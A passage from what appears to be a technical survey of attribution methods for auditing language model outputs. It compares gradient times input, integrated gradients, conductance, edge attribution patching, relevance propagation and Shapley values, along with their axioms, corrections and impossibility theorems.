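Different circuits can still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models as they copied sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits had different edges, but they mostly worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the performance. An auditor can therefore check whether averaging makes sense by finding units with one group of prompts and testing them on another.

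*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components reuse the same parts across inputs, while circuits made of neurons mostly don't. An average over heads is therefore more likely to describe individual prompts than an average over neurons. The choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that shared only 23 percent of their combined components, while the circuits one of those methods found for different tasks shared 56 percent.

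## Gradient measures and integrated gradients

Gradients take much less computation than Shapley values. One forward and one backward pass, the same calculation used in training, give the gradient of the output with respect to every token and internal unit. But a gradient measures only the effect of a slight change in a unit's value, whereas an auditor usually wants to know the effect of a large one, such as removing the unit. In a nonlinear model, these effects can be completely different.

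### Gradient times input

Let $f$ be the output, $x_i$ the actual value of unit $i$, and $x'_i$ its value in the comparison case. Gradient times input gives the unit a score of

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The name fits the common case in which $x'_i$ is 0. A token's vector contains many numbers, so the token's score is the sum of their scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that interpretability researchers rediscovered this measure and named it attribution patching. The measure estimates the effect of patching each unit without running the model separately for each one.

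By the chain rule, the gradient is a signed path sum whose edge weights are local derivatives. Each local derivative is the rate at which the later node changes with the earlier one. In the first example with "key" and "cabinets", the local derivatives equal the original edge weights, so the gradients are 5 and −2. Suppose instead that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are ReLU neurons, which pass changes on when active and block them when inactive. If $h_2$ is inactive on a particular prompt, every path through it contributes zero, and the gradients become 6 and 0.

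The gradient keeps the signs that the influence score discards, so gradient times input gives the correct scores in the network where the two routes from $x_1$ cancel.

### Saturation

In the OR case of the two suspicious instructions, $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. When both are present, the sum is 2, so slightly reducing either input leaves $y$ at 1, and both gradients are 0. In the AND case, both gradients are 1. Gradient times input gives the same scores as leave-one-out in both cases, so it also misses redundant causes.

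Saturation can also hide a single cause that leave-one-out would find. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients solves this problem by adding up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

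$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

In the OR case, the line runs through the points $(t, t)$, and $y$ rises until $t = 1/2$. Both gradients are 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each instruction scores 1/2. In the AND case, the gradients are 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so each instruction again scores 1/2. These scores equal the Shapley values, which also can't distinguish OR from AND. An impossibility theorem extends this limit to complete and linear methods in general.

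In practice, software averages the gradient over a finite number of points, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300. Using too few points can make the scores much worse. Arora and colleagues ranked the components of four language models, kept only the highest-ranked ones active, and measured how much of the original logit difference was restored as they increased the number kept. On the resulting scale, where a random ranking gets about 0.25, integrated gradients averaged 0.82 with 5 points, 1.30 with 10 and 1.29 with 30.

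### The axioms

Integrated gradients satisfies these axioms wherever the integral exists:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in only one unit and the output differs too, that unit's score is not 0 |
| Null player | A unit that never affects the output scores 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores |
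| Linearity | If $f$ is a weighted sum of two models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores |
| Symmetry | If swapping two units never changes the output, and their values are equal in both the input and the baseline, their scores are equal |

Unlike the influence score, integrated gradients is implementation invariant. It gives 0, 1 and −0.5 for both the network with cancelling routes and the one that computed the same output directly, whereas the influence score differed between the two.

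The integral doesn't always exist. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs going from 0 to 1. The path runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where neither partial derivative exists. Software that treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0 returns scores anyway. If the network computes the maximum as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, all the credit goes to $x_2$, and if it computes $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, all the credit goes to $x_1$. An auditor who sees two interchangeable tokens with very different scores should therefore check for ties of this kind.

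### The route from the baseline

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. Take $f = x_1x_2$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. On the straight line, the gradient for each input equals the other input's value, $t$, so each input scores $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$. If $x_1$ moves first, $f$ stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0. Then $x_2$ moves and raises $f$ to 1, so the scores are 0 and 1. Moving $x_2$ first gives 1 and 0. The Shapley value averages the scores from these two routes, which gives 1/2 for each input.

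The Shapley value and integrated gradients don't always agree. For $f = x_1^2x_2$, with both inputs again going from 0 to 1, integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are still 1/2 each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive when the exponent is 100 instead of 2. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference between these two answers somewhat subjective.

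For text, points between two token vectors usually don't correspond to any words, so the straight line passes through inputs the model never receives. The paths used for the Shapley value contain only real tokens if the baseline is a real prompt, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns that mixtures of an input and a baseline can also be unlike anything in training.

### The uniqueness claim and its corrections

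*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argued for integrating the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It first used Friedman's 2004 theorem on sharing the cost of a project to conclude that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path between those two points, satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the null player axiom. It then proved that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

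Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the first step was wrong. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost never falls when someone demands more and that nobody's share is negative, but neither assumption holds for a logit. Under these assumptions, the theorem allows only monotone routes, on which each input moves in one direction, and averages of such routes. Without these assumptions, a route that doubles back also satisfies the four axioms.

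The function $f = x_1x_2$ shows the problem. Suppose the route goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), and then through (0, 1) to (1, 1). This route gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the negative score for $x_2$ makes no sense because raising $x_2$ never lowers $f$ on this square.

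Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving any input toward its actual value never lowers the output, no score may be negative. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the null player axiom are averages of monotone path methods. Their proof covers smooth models and extends to ReLU networks under some technical conditions. The Shapley value is one of these averages, so the repaired theorem doesn't single out integrated gradients.

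Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that the second step also had a gap. Symmetry restricts the route only when two inputs have equal baseline values and equal actual values, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and another route in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same if, for example, we convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The route must then have the same shape for every input, so it has to be straight everywhere.

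Their 2023 paper proves four characterizations of integrated gradients:

| Among which methods | Axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Path methods with a single monotone route | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline input | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline input | Linearity, completeness, null player, symmetric monotonicity |
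| All methods with a baseline input, for smooth models only | Credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, continuity |

The first result allows only one route, which excludes the Shapley value. The second uses proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this requirement seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model.

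Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the gradient for one input is everywhere at least as large as the gradient for another, the first input's score per unit of change is also at least as large. For ReLU networks, the third result needs either a version of this axiom that allows for corners or non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom. The fourth result assumes the 2/3 and 1/3 split from the example above, so it will persuade only readers who already prefer that split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single attribution method is best for every purpose.

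### Scores for internal units

Conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units. As the input moves along the straight line, the value $h_j$ of a hidden unit changes as well, and its conductance is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt$$

The conductances of all units in a layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ if no connection bypasses the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the heads and MLPs, so it has to count as one of the units. Conductance is also a path method, but its path through the hidden values may reverse direction, because these values can rise and fall as the input moves from $x'$ to $x$.

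Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on ResNet-152, an image classifier. In an early layer, setting the units with the highest average conductance to zero first quickly destroyed the model's accuracy. Zeroing the units with the lowest conductance first preserved accuracy better than zeroing units in random order. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

They also looked for the units responsible for the score of one part of an image. In a picture with two traffic lights, they removed the 1 percent of units in a layer that contributed most to the score of the light on the right. The attribution moved to the light on the left, and the model's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. The removed units did account for the attribution to the right light, but the left light was enough to keep the model's confidence high without them.

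Many interpretability studies use a simpler formula that multiplies the total change in $h_j$ by the average gradient with respect to $h_j$. Arora and colleagues call this technically incorrect. If a unit's value rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0, its total change is 0, so the simpler formula always gives 0. If the gradient is 2 during the rise and 1 during the fall, the conductance is 2 − 1 = 1. In their tests the two methods performed almost equally, with average scores of 0.82 for the simpler formula and 0.83 for conductance. A related method, influence-directed explanation, averages an internal unit's gradient over a distribution of inputs that the auditor chooses.

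An auditor may also want to know how much each feature in one layer contributed to each feature in the next. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, uses a change of coordinates to argue for integrated gradients here. A layer's activations form a vector, which any set of perpendicular axes can describe. If we rotate the axes until one points along the vector, all other coordinates are 0, so the coordinate on that axis should get all the credit. According to the post, the straight line is the only monotone route that always gives it all the credit. Since the proof starts from Friedman's theorem, it has the same gap as the 2017 argument and also needs the positivity axiom.

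The method is also efficient for this task. With 1,000 features in each layer, testing every pair separately by removing features takes a million forward passes. Integrated gradients takes about 1,000 backward passes for each point on the line, or about 10,000 with ten points.

Choosing a baseline between layers is harder. Apollo Research considers the average activation over the training data, but passing one layer's average through the network usually doesn't produce the next layer's average, so the scores would not add up from layer to layer. On a single prompt, the coordinate argument also gives a trivial answer, because the direction that mattered is always the activation vector itself. Apollo Research therefore takes the root mean square of the scores from many prompts. This breaks completeness, and the result describes the collection of prompts instead of the one output under audit.

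In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that completeness is worth having and thought no sensible method could achieve it. The reply was that scores without some bound hardly count as attributions. An auditor needs completeness to report shares of responsibility, but not to decide which unit to test first.

### Scores for edges

Edge attribution patching applies gradient times input to the connections between components. Let $a_i$ be the output of component $i$ on the actual prompt, $\tilde a_i$ its output on a comparison prompt, and $h_j$ the input to a later component $j$. The edge's score is

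$$(a_i - \tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}$$

where the dot means that we multiply matching numbers and add the products. The gradient covers every path from $j$ to the output, so the score is a path sum limited to paths that begin with this edge. Adding up the scores of all edges that leave a component gives the component's own score. One backward pass is enough for all edges, while direct patching needs a separate run for each.

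The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods using the same kind of score as Arora and colleagues, but for edges. The average score was 0.93 for edge attribution patching, 1.30 when the gradient was averaged over points between the two sets of activations, and 1.56 when it was averaged over points between the two inputs.

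### How softmax and normalization distort gradients

Integrated gradients can't remove every distortion. One source is the softmax in each attention head. Let $e_j$ be the attention score for position $j$ before softmax, $w_j$ the resulting weight, and $g_j$ the rate at which the output changes with $w_j$. Edin and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} = w_j \sum_{k \ne j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

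If all positions with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to 0, and so is the gradient.

For example, suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position and the output remains 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores. This is the OR case inside a single head. Edin and colleagues call it attention self-repair and found it in every input they tested. It occurred on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

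The correction by Edin and colleagues flattens the softmax weights when it computes the gradient. If the third position in the example has a weight of about 0.01 instead of 0, the gradient for the first score is about 0.005, and the correction roughly triples it. The correction assumes that all the interacting scores change together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and that the causal question determines whether to estimate a joint or an individual effect.

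Normalization causes a different distortion. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the logit is the first number of the result, 0.6. Gradient times input, with a baseline of 0, gives the two numbers scores of 0.384 and −0.384. These scores always add up to 0 because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalized result. Removing the first number would lower the logit by the full 0.6, so its score is too low. If we treat the length of 5 as a constant, the scores are 0.6 and 0. These add up to the logit but don't reflect that removing the second number would raise the logit to 1.

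Gradient times input can count the same effect twice when an input affects both factors of a product. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 would lower the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key. Halving the gradient corrects this. Integrated gradients gives 180 without a correction, because the gradient in this example grows steadily from 0 as the input goes from 0 to 3, so its average is half its final value.

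Edin and colleagues combine the three corrections in a method called GIM. They tested how much removing the highest-scoring tokens hurts the prediction, where a larger number is better. These are the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
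| AttnLRP | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 | not tested |
| GIM | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Integrated gradients failed almost completely on the Qwen model, with scores of 0.03 or less on five of the six datasets. On Gemma 2 2B it did slightly better than GIM on three datasets. Its axioms hold equally for both models, so an auditor can't rely on them to rule out failures like this.

The softmax correction contributed little to GIM's results for tokens. On BoolQ, leaving it out lowered the score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.59 to 0.53. Leaving out the normalization correction lowered it to 0.37, and leaving out the product correction lowered it to 0.09.

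### Relevance propagation

AttnLRP, the method that Tan and colleagues used to explain model failures, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. This approach starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs according to a fixed rule, usually in proportion to what each input contributed. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, the rules aim to keep the total constant:

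$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}$$

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list rules for the parts of a transformer:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Treat the scale as a constant |
| Activation function | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two signals | Give half the relevance to each |

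For linear layers, the simplest rule is the same as gradient times input. The γ-rule variant gives extra weight to positive contributions, so it shows an auditor less of the evidence against an output. Software can apply all these rules in one backward pass by changing the local derivatives. The result is again a signed path sum, but through a linear simplification of the model.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that relevance propagation violates implementation invariance. For example, suppose $f = x_1^2x_2$ and both inputs are 1. Under the rule for products, each input gets 1/2 if the network first multiplies $x_1$ by itself and then by $x_2$. If it first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then by $x_1$ again, $x_1$ gets 3/4 and $x_2$ gets 1/4. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3 either way. *LIG* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying integrated gradients within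 each layer of a transformer, with completeness in place of the conservation rule. It then divides the scores by the total change, which makes them unstable when that change is close to 0.

The rules often work well despite the objection. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared methods on models of gene activity by masking the genes each method ranked highest. Two of the models were built on language models. On the one built on Gemma 2, relevance propagation and integrated gradients had similar faithfulness scores, 1.198 and 1.160. On the one built on Pythia, relevance propagation scored 1.085 and integrated gradients scored 0.068.

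Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules on internal units, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.006 for gradient times input and 0.956 for their method, RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Arora and colleagues found a weaker result when they used the scores to choose components to keep. RelP averaged 0.72, better than gradient times input at 0.46 but well below integrated gradients with ten points (1.30) and AttnLRP (1.32). On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25, no better than a random ranking. The tests differ, because patching changes one component at a time while this benchmark replaces many together, but the rule for attention also matters. When Arora and colleagues let gradients pass through the attention weights, RelP's score on that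 task rose to 1.41, although its average over all tasks rose only to 0.85. Treating attention weights as constants misses components that determine where the heads attend, an omission that also limits attribution graphs.

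## Which axioms an audit of a harmful output needs

Integrated gradients satisfied the same axioms on every model that Edin and colleagues tested, but its scores were nearly useless on one of them. An auditor therefore needs to know which mistakes each axiom does and doesn't prevent.

### What goes wrong without each axiom

Without the null player axiom, an auditor may blame a part of the prompt that has no effect. In the network with cancelling routes, the influence score gives 8/11 of the credit to an input that never changes the output. If that input were a sentence in a company's system prompt, the company could delete the sentence and still get the harmful output.

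The axiom covers only units that never affect the output, whichever other units are present. In a real transformer, changing almost any token shifts the logits a little, so few tokens qualify. The Shapley value still limits the credit the other tokens can receive, because it averages the effects of adding a token alongside different sets of other tokens and so can't exceed the largest of those effects.

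A stricter axiom might give a score of 0 to any unit whose removal leaves this particular output unchanged. No complete method can satisfy it. In the OR case with the two suspicious instructions, removing either one changes nothing, so both would score 0, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) likewise warn in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that simple local versions of the null player axiom lead to contradictions.

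Without completeness, the scores can add up to less or more than the change in the output, and converting them to percentages hides the discrepancy. Completeness is also easy to check, and *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recommends axioms as a sanity check on software. If a logit difference changes by 4 and the scores add up to 3.2, the code may have a bug or use too few points on the line from the baseline. Some methods fail the check by design. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that relevance propagation loses the share that goes to bias terms and to the small numbers that stabilize its divisions.

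Passing the completeness check is little evidence that any individual score is correct. Dividing the change in output equally among all tokens satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and implementation invariance. The null player axiom excludes this rule because it requires a token that has no effect on the output to score zero.

A score with the wrong sign can make an auditor mistake a safeguard for a cause. Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "Never explain how to make weapons". This sentence lowers the logit of a compliant first word, but the rest of the prompt outweighs it. Attention rollout can only give the sentence a positive score. An operator who trusts that score might delete the sentence and make harmful answers more likely.

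Non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that repaired the theory of integrated gradients, doesn't prevent this. It forbids negative scores when no input lowers the output, so any method that never gives negative scores satisfies it. An audit needs a version that applies to each unit separately. If moving a unit toward its actual value can never raise the output, its score must not be positive. If the move can never lower the output, the score must not be negative. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy this version, because the effects they average for such a unit all have the same sign. The null player axiom follows from it, since a unit with no effect meets both conditions and must therefore score zero.

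Implementation invariance matters when the units are inputs. If an engineer merges two matrices to make a model faster without changing any output, every word in the prompt has the same effect as before, so an attribution method that now attributes the output to different words is misleading. The axiom has no clear meaning for internal units. The network with cancelling routes contains $h_1$ and $h_2$, but a network that computes the same function directly contains neither. An auditor who asks which component carried harmful information needs an answer that depends on the implementation. Edge Compensation is a better requirement for internal units because it prevents the arbitrary scale of one neuron from changing the scores of others.

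Whether relevance propagation is implementation invariant depends on its rules. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list it among the methods that violate the axiom, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as satisfying the axiom under standard rules, and both can be right. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the simplest rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, which depend only on the function the network computes. A transformer also needs a rule for products, which breaks the axiom, as the example of $x_1^2x_2$ showed.

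Without the symmetry axiom, a method could put all the blame on one of two interchangeable sources, such as two websites that supply the same harmful passage. But the axiom applies only if swapping the two never changes the output. Position usually matters in a transformer, so unequal scores for identical passages aren't necessarily an error. Anonymity is weaker and requires only that renaming the units doesn't change their scores. A method violates it if the scores depend on the order in which software lists the units. This can happen when a method uses a single maximum flow for the whole graph, or with the greedy circuit search that returns only one of two necessary components.

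Linearity makes contrastive scores consistent. A token's score for the target logit minus its score for the foil logit equals its score for the difference between the two logits. Without linearity, the result could depend on whether the auditor subtracts before or after calculating the scores. This guarantee doesn't carry over from logits to probabilities, because softmax isn't linear.

Most audits should avoid Edge Multiplication, an axiom Was and Skibski use to characterize PageRank, because it discards magnitude. Under this axiom, a sentence that supplies 60 percent of the input to a harmful logit gets the same score whether the logit rose by 0.1 or by 10.

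### The measures compared

The table applies the axioms to the model's output, with tokens as the units. P means a proof exists, R means a counterexample refutes the axiom, and n/a means the axiom doesn't apply. "Sign" is the requirement for each unit separately. All the measures satisfy Anonymity if attention flow uses a separate maximum flow for each token.

| Measure | Null player | Complete | Sign | Implementation invariant | Symmetric | Linear | Edge Multiplication |
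|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout, attention flow | R | R | R | R | R | R | n/a |
| Influence score | R | R | R | R | R | R | P |
| Signed path sum, relevance propagation | R | R | R | R | R | P | R |
| Gradient times input | P | R | P | P | P | P | n/a |
| Leave-one-out | P | R | P | P | P | P | n/a |
| Integrated gradients | P | P | P | P | P | P | n/a |
| Shapley value | P | P | P | P | P | P | n/a |

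Rollout and flow fail most of the axioms on a model whose heads copy nothing. The model's output never changes, but every token it can attend to still gets a positive score, and the scores depend on attention patterns that have no effect. Both methods fail linearity because doubling all the logits leaves their scores unchanged. The axioms in the table are about the model, whereas those that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht state for their flow scores are about a game defined on the flow.

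The influence score violates the null player axiom, the sign requirement and implementation invariance, as the network with cancelling routes shows. It violates completeness and linearity because the scores add up to 1 however much the output changes. It also violates symmetry. Suppose one unit computes $2x_1 + x_2$, another computes $x_1$, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is $x_1 + x_2$, which is symmetric in the inputs, but when both inputs are 1, their influence scores are 3/4 and 1/4.

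Signed path sums and relevance propagation usually treat the scale in a normalization step as a constant, which makes them violate the first five axioms. For example, a layer that divides a positive number by its own size always outputs 1. With the size held constant, these methods give the number all the credit for an output it can't change. The proof of linearity assumes the simplest propagation rules and a network that runs two models side by side and adds their outputs. The proofs for integrated gradients and gradient times input also assume that the relevant gradients exist.

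Failing an axiom sometimes matters little in practice, because a counterexample shows that an error is possible but not how often it occurs. Relevance propagation fails six of the seven axioms in the table, but AttnLRP did much better than integrated gradients in several of the tests in the previous section.

### Which axioms suit which question

Leave-one-out measures, by definition, whether the output would have changed without a unit. A complete method can't always do this, because its scores must add up to the total change in output. In the AND case, removing either unit changes the output by 1, so the correct scores add up to 2, but the total change is only 1.

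Completeness is essential for determining what share of the output is due to each unit. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom. But any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry gives both units a score of 1/2 in the AND case and in the OR case, so its scores can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

A question about the route concerns internal edges, so implementation invariance doesn't apply. The auditor needs the correct sign on each edge, and the credit entering a component should equal the credit leaving it. Shapley Flow's axioms guarantee this balance. Edge Compensation is also useful.

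### When complete and linear scores are no better than guessing

The AND and OR cases show that different behaviour can produce the same scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about predicting how a model behaves when one of its inputs changes.

They treat the prediction as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of being right over all the models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. A biased coin raises one at the expense of the other, but the sum stays at 1. The theorem proves that no way of using complete and linear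 scores does better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of the individual inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline has values outside the range the user asks about, and that the class of models includes ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition when the chosen behaviour is itself made of straight-line pieces.

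A model with one input is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let the input's actual value be 3 and its baseline value 0. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(3) - f(0)$, and we can choose these four models:

| Model | Output for inputs from 2 to 4 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x - 3$ | 0 | 0 |
| B | $3 - x$ | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | $x - 3$ | −5 | 5 |

Each model follows a straight line between 0 and 2. Near the actual input, 3, A rises, B falls and C stays flat, but all three have a score of 0. A and D are identical near 3 but have different scores. The score depends on the model's behavior at the baseline, while the question is about its behavior near 3. The construction works for any number of inputs because, by linearity, we can add separate functions of the other inputs without changing this input's score.

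The theorem limits what users can infer from complete and linear attribution methods. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

It is also a worst-case result. The scores must be misleading for some models in a rich class, but the audited model might not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Then they tried to predict the answers from the scores.

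SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Gradients have a theoretical advantage for very small changes because they don't depend on a distant baseline. All the networks were small and none processed text, so we can't infer from these results how often the scores would mislead an auditor of a language model.

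The theorem covers inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values. A sentence in a prompt has only two values, present or absent. If the baseline is the prompt without the sentence, there is no third value to ask about, so this construction doesn't apply. The AND and OR cases still show that complete scores can hide what happens when an auditor removes a sentence.

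The remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether moving one input by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, the user tries $n$ random values in that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

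With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough to detect an effect at least 92 percent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs would need roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 percent. Likewise, an auditor can test the effect of deleting single sentences from a prompt in relatively few runs, but can't test every combination.

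### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

A second impossibility theorem concerns collinear (strongly correlated) features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers three properties of a ranking of features by importance. A faithful ranking agrees with the scores in the model it describes. A stable ranking is the same for every model in the class. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the axiom that scores add up.

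Suppose a lender trains a model on income and on the ratio of debt to income, which carry much of the same information. With one random seed, the model relies more on income, and with another, it relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. That order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer.

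The theorem holds for any class that contains two such models for each pair of collinear features. According to the paper, these classes include gradient-boosted trees and Lasso, a form of linear regression that keeps only some of the features. Neural networks also qualify if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant. In random forests, the difference in importance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

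The theorem matters if an auditor wants to extend a finding about one model to its next version or to every model trained on the same data. It doesn't limit what the auditor can say about one fixed model, because stability across models isn't at issue and sorting the features by that model's own scores gives a faithful and complete ranking, apart from ties.

Rankings often change in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68 percent of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than 10 percent of the models. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause this. In one set of loan data, every correlated pair was stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

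The evidence for language models is preliminary. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT with five random seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5 percent of adjacent token pairs, including "not" and "bad". But attention received is a poor measure of influence, so the result doesn't show that the words affecting the output changed.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the scores over about 25 retrained models and report ties between features they can't separate. Retraining a large language model that many times would be far too expensive. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas an audit of a harmful output concerns the specific model that wrote it.

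### Are axioms worth having?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defends axioms partly because they don't depend on a dataset. A proof holds whenever its assumptions do, while a benchmark result may not carry over to the next model. Auditors can also use axioms to trace a disagreement between two methods to a specific choice, such as the baseline, and then justify or change that choice. On this view, axioms are a minimum guarantee, and a method that can attribute an output to an irrelevant sentence has a known defect even if it does well on average.

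Critics object that the choice of axioms is arbitrary. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers none of them absolutely necessary and observes that papers usually choose different axioms and then conclude that only their own method satisfies them. For example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value are each the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are often too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth model, the scores of any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the null player axiom have the form

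$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + r_i$$

The first term is gradient times input, and the remainder $r_i$ is zero if the model is linear. If the method also changes only gradually with the model, the remainder is small for a nearly linear model. But its bound grows with the model's curvature and the number of inputs, so it may allow a large remainder in a language model. In the benchmark by Arora and colleagues, integrated gradients did far better than gradient times input, so the remainder can matter a lot. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that the axioms make all methods alike in practice.

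The more serious objection is that axioms give false assurance. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The null player axiom guarantees only the reverse, that a unit with no effect scores zero. Suppose either of two instructions alone makes a model produce a harmful answer, but together they make it refuse. Each instruction has an effect of 1 when added first and −1 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0, even though deleting either one would bring the harmful answer back.

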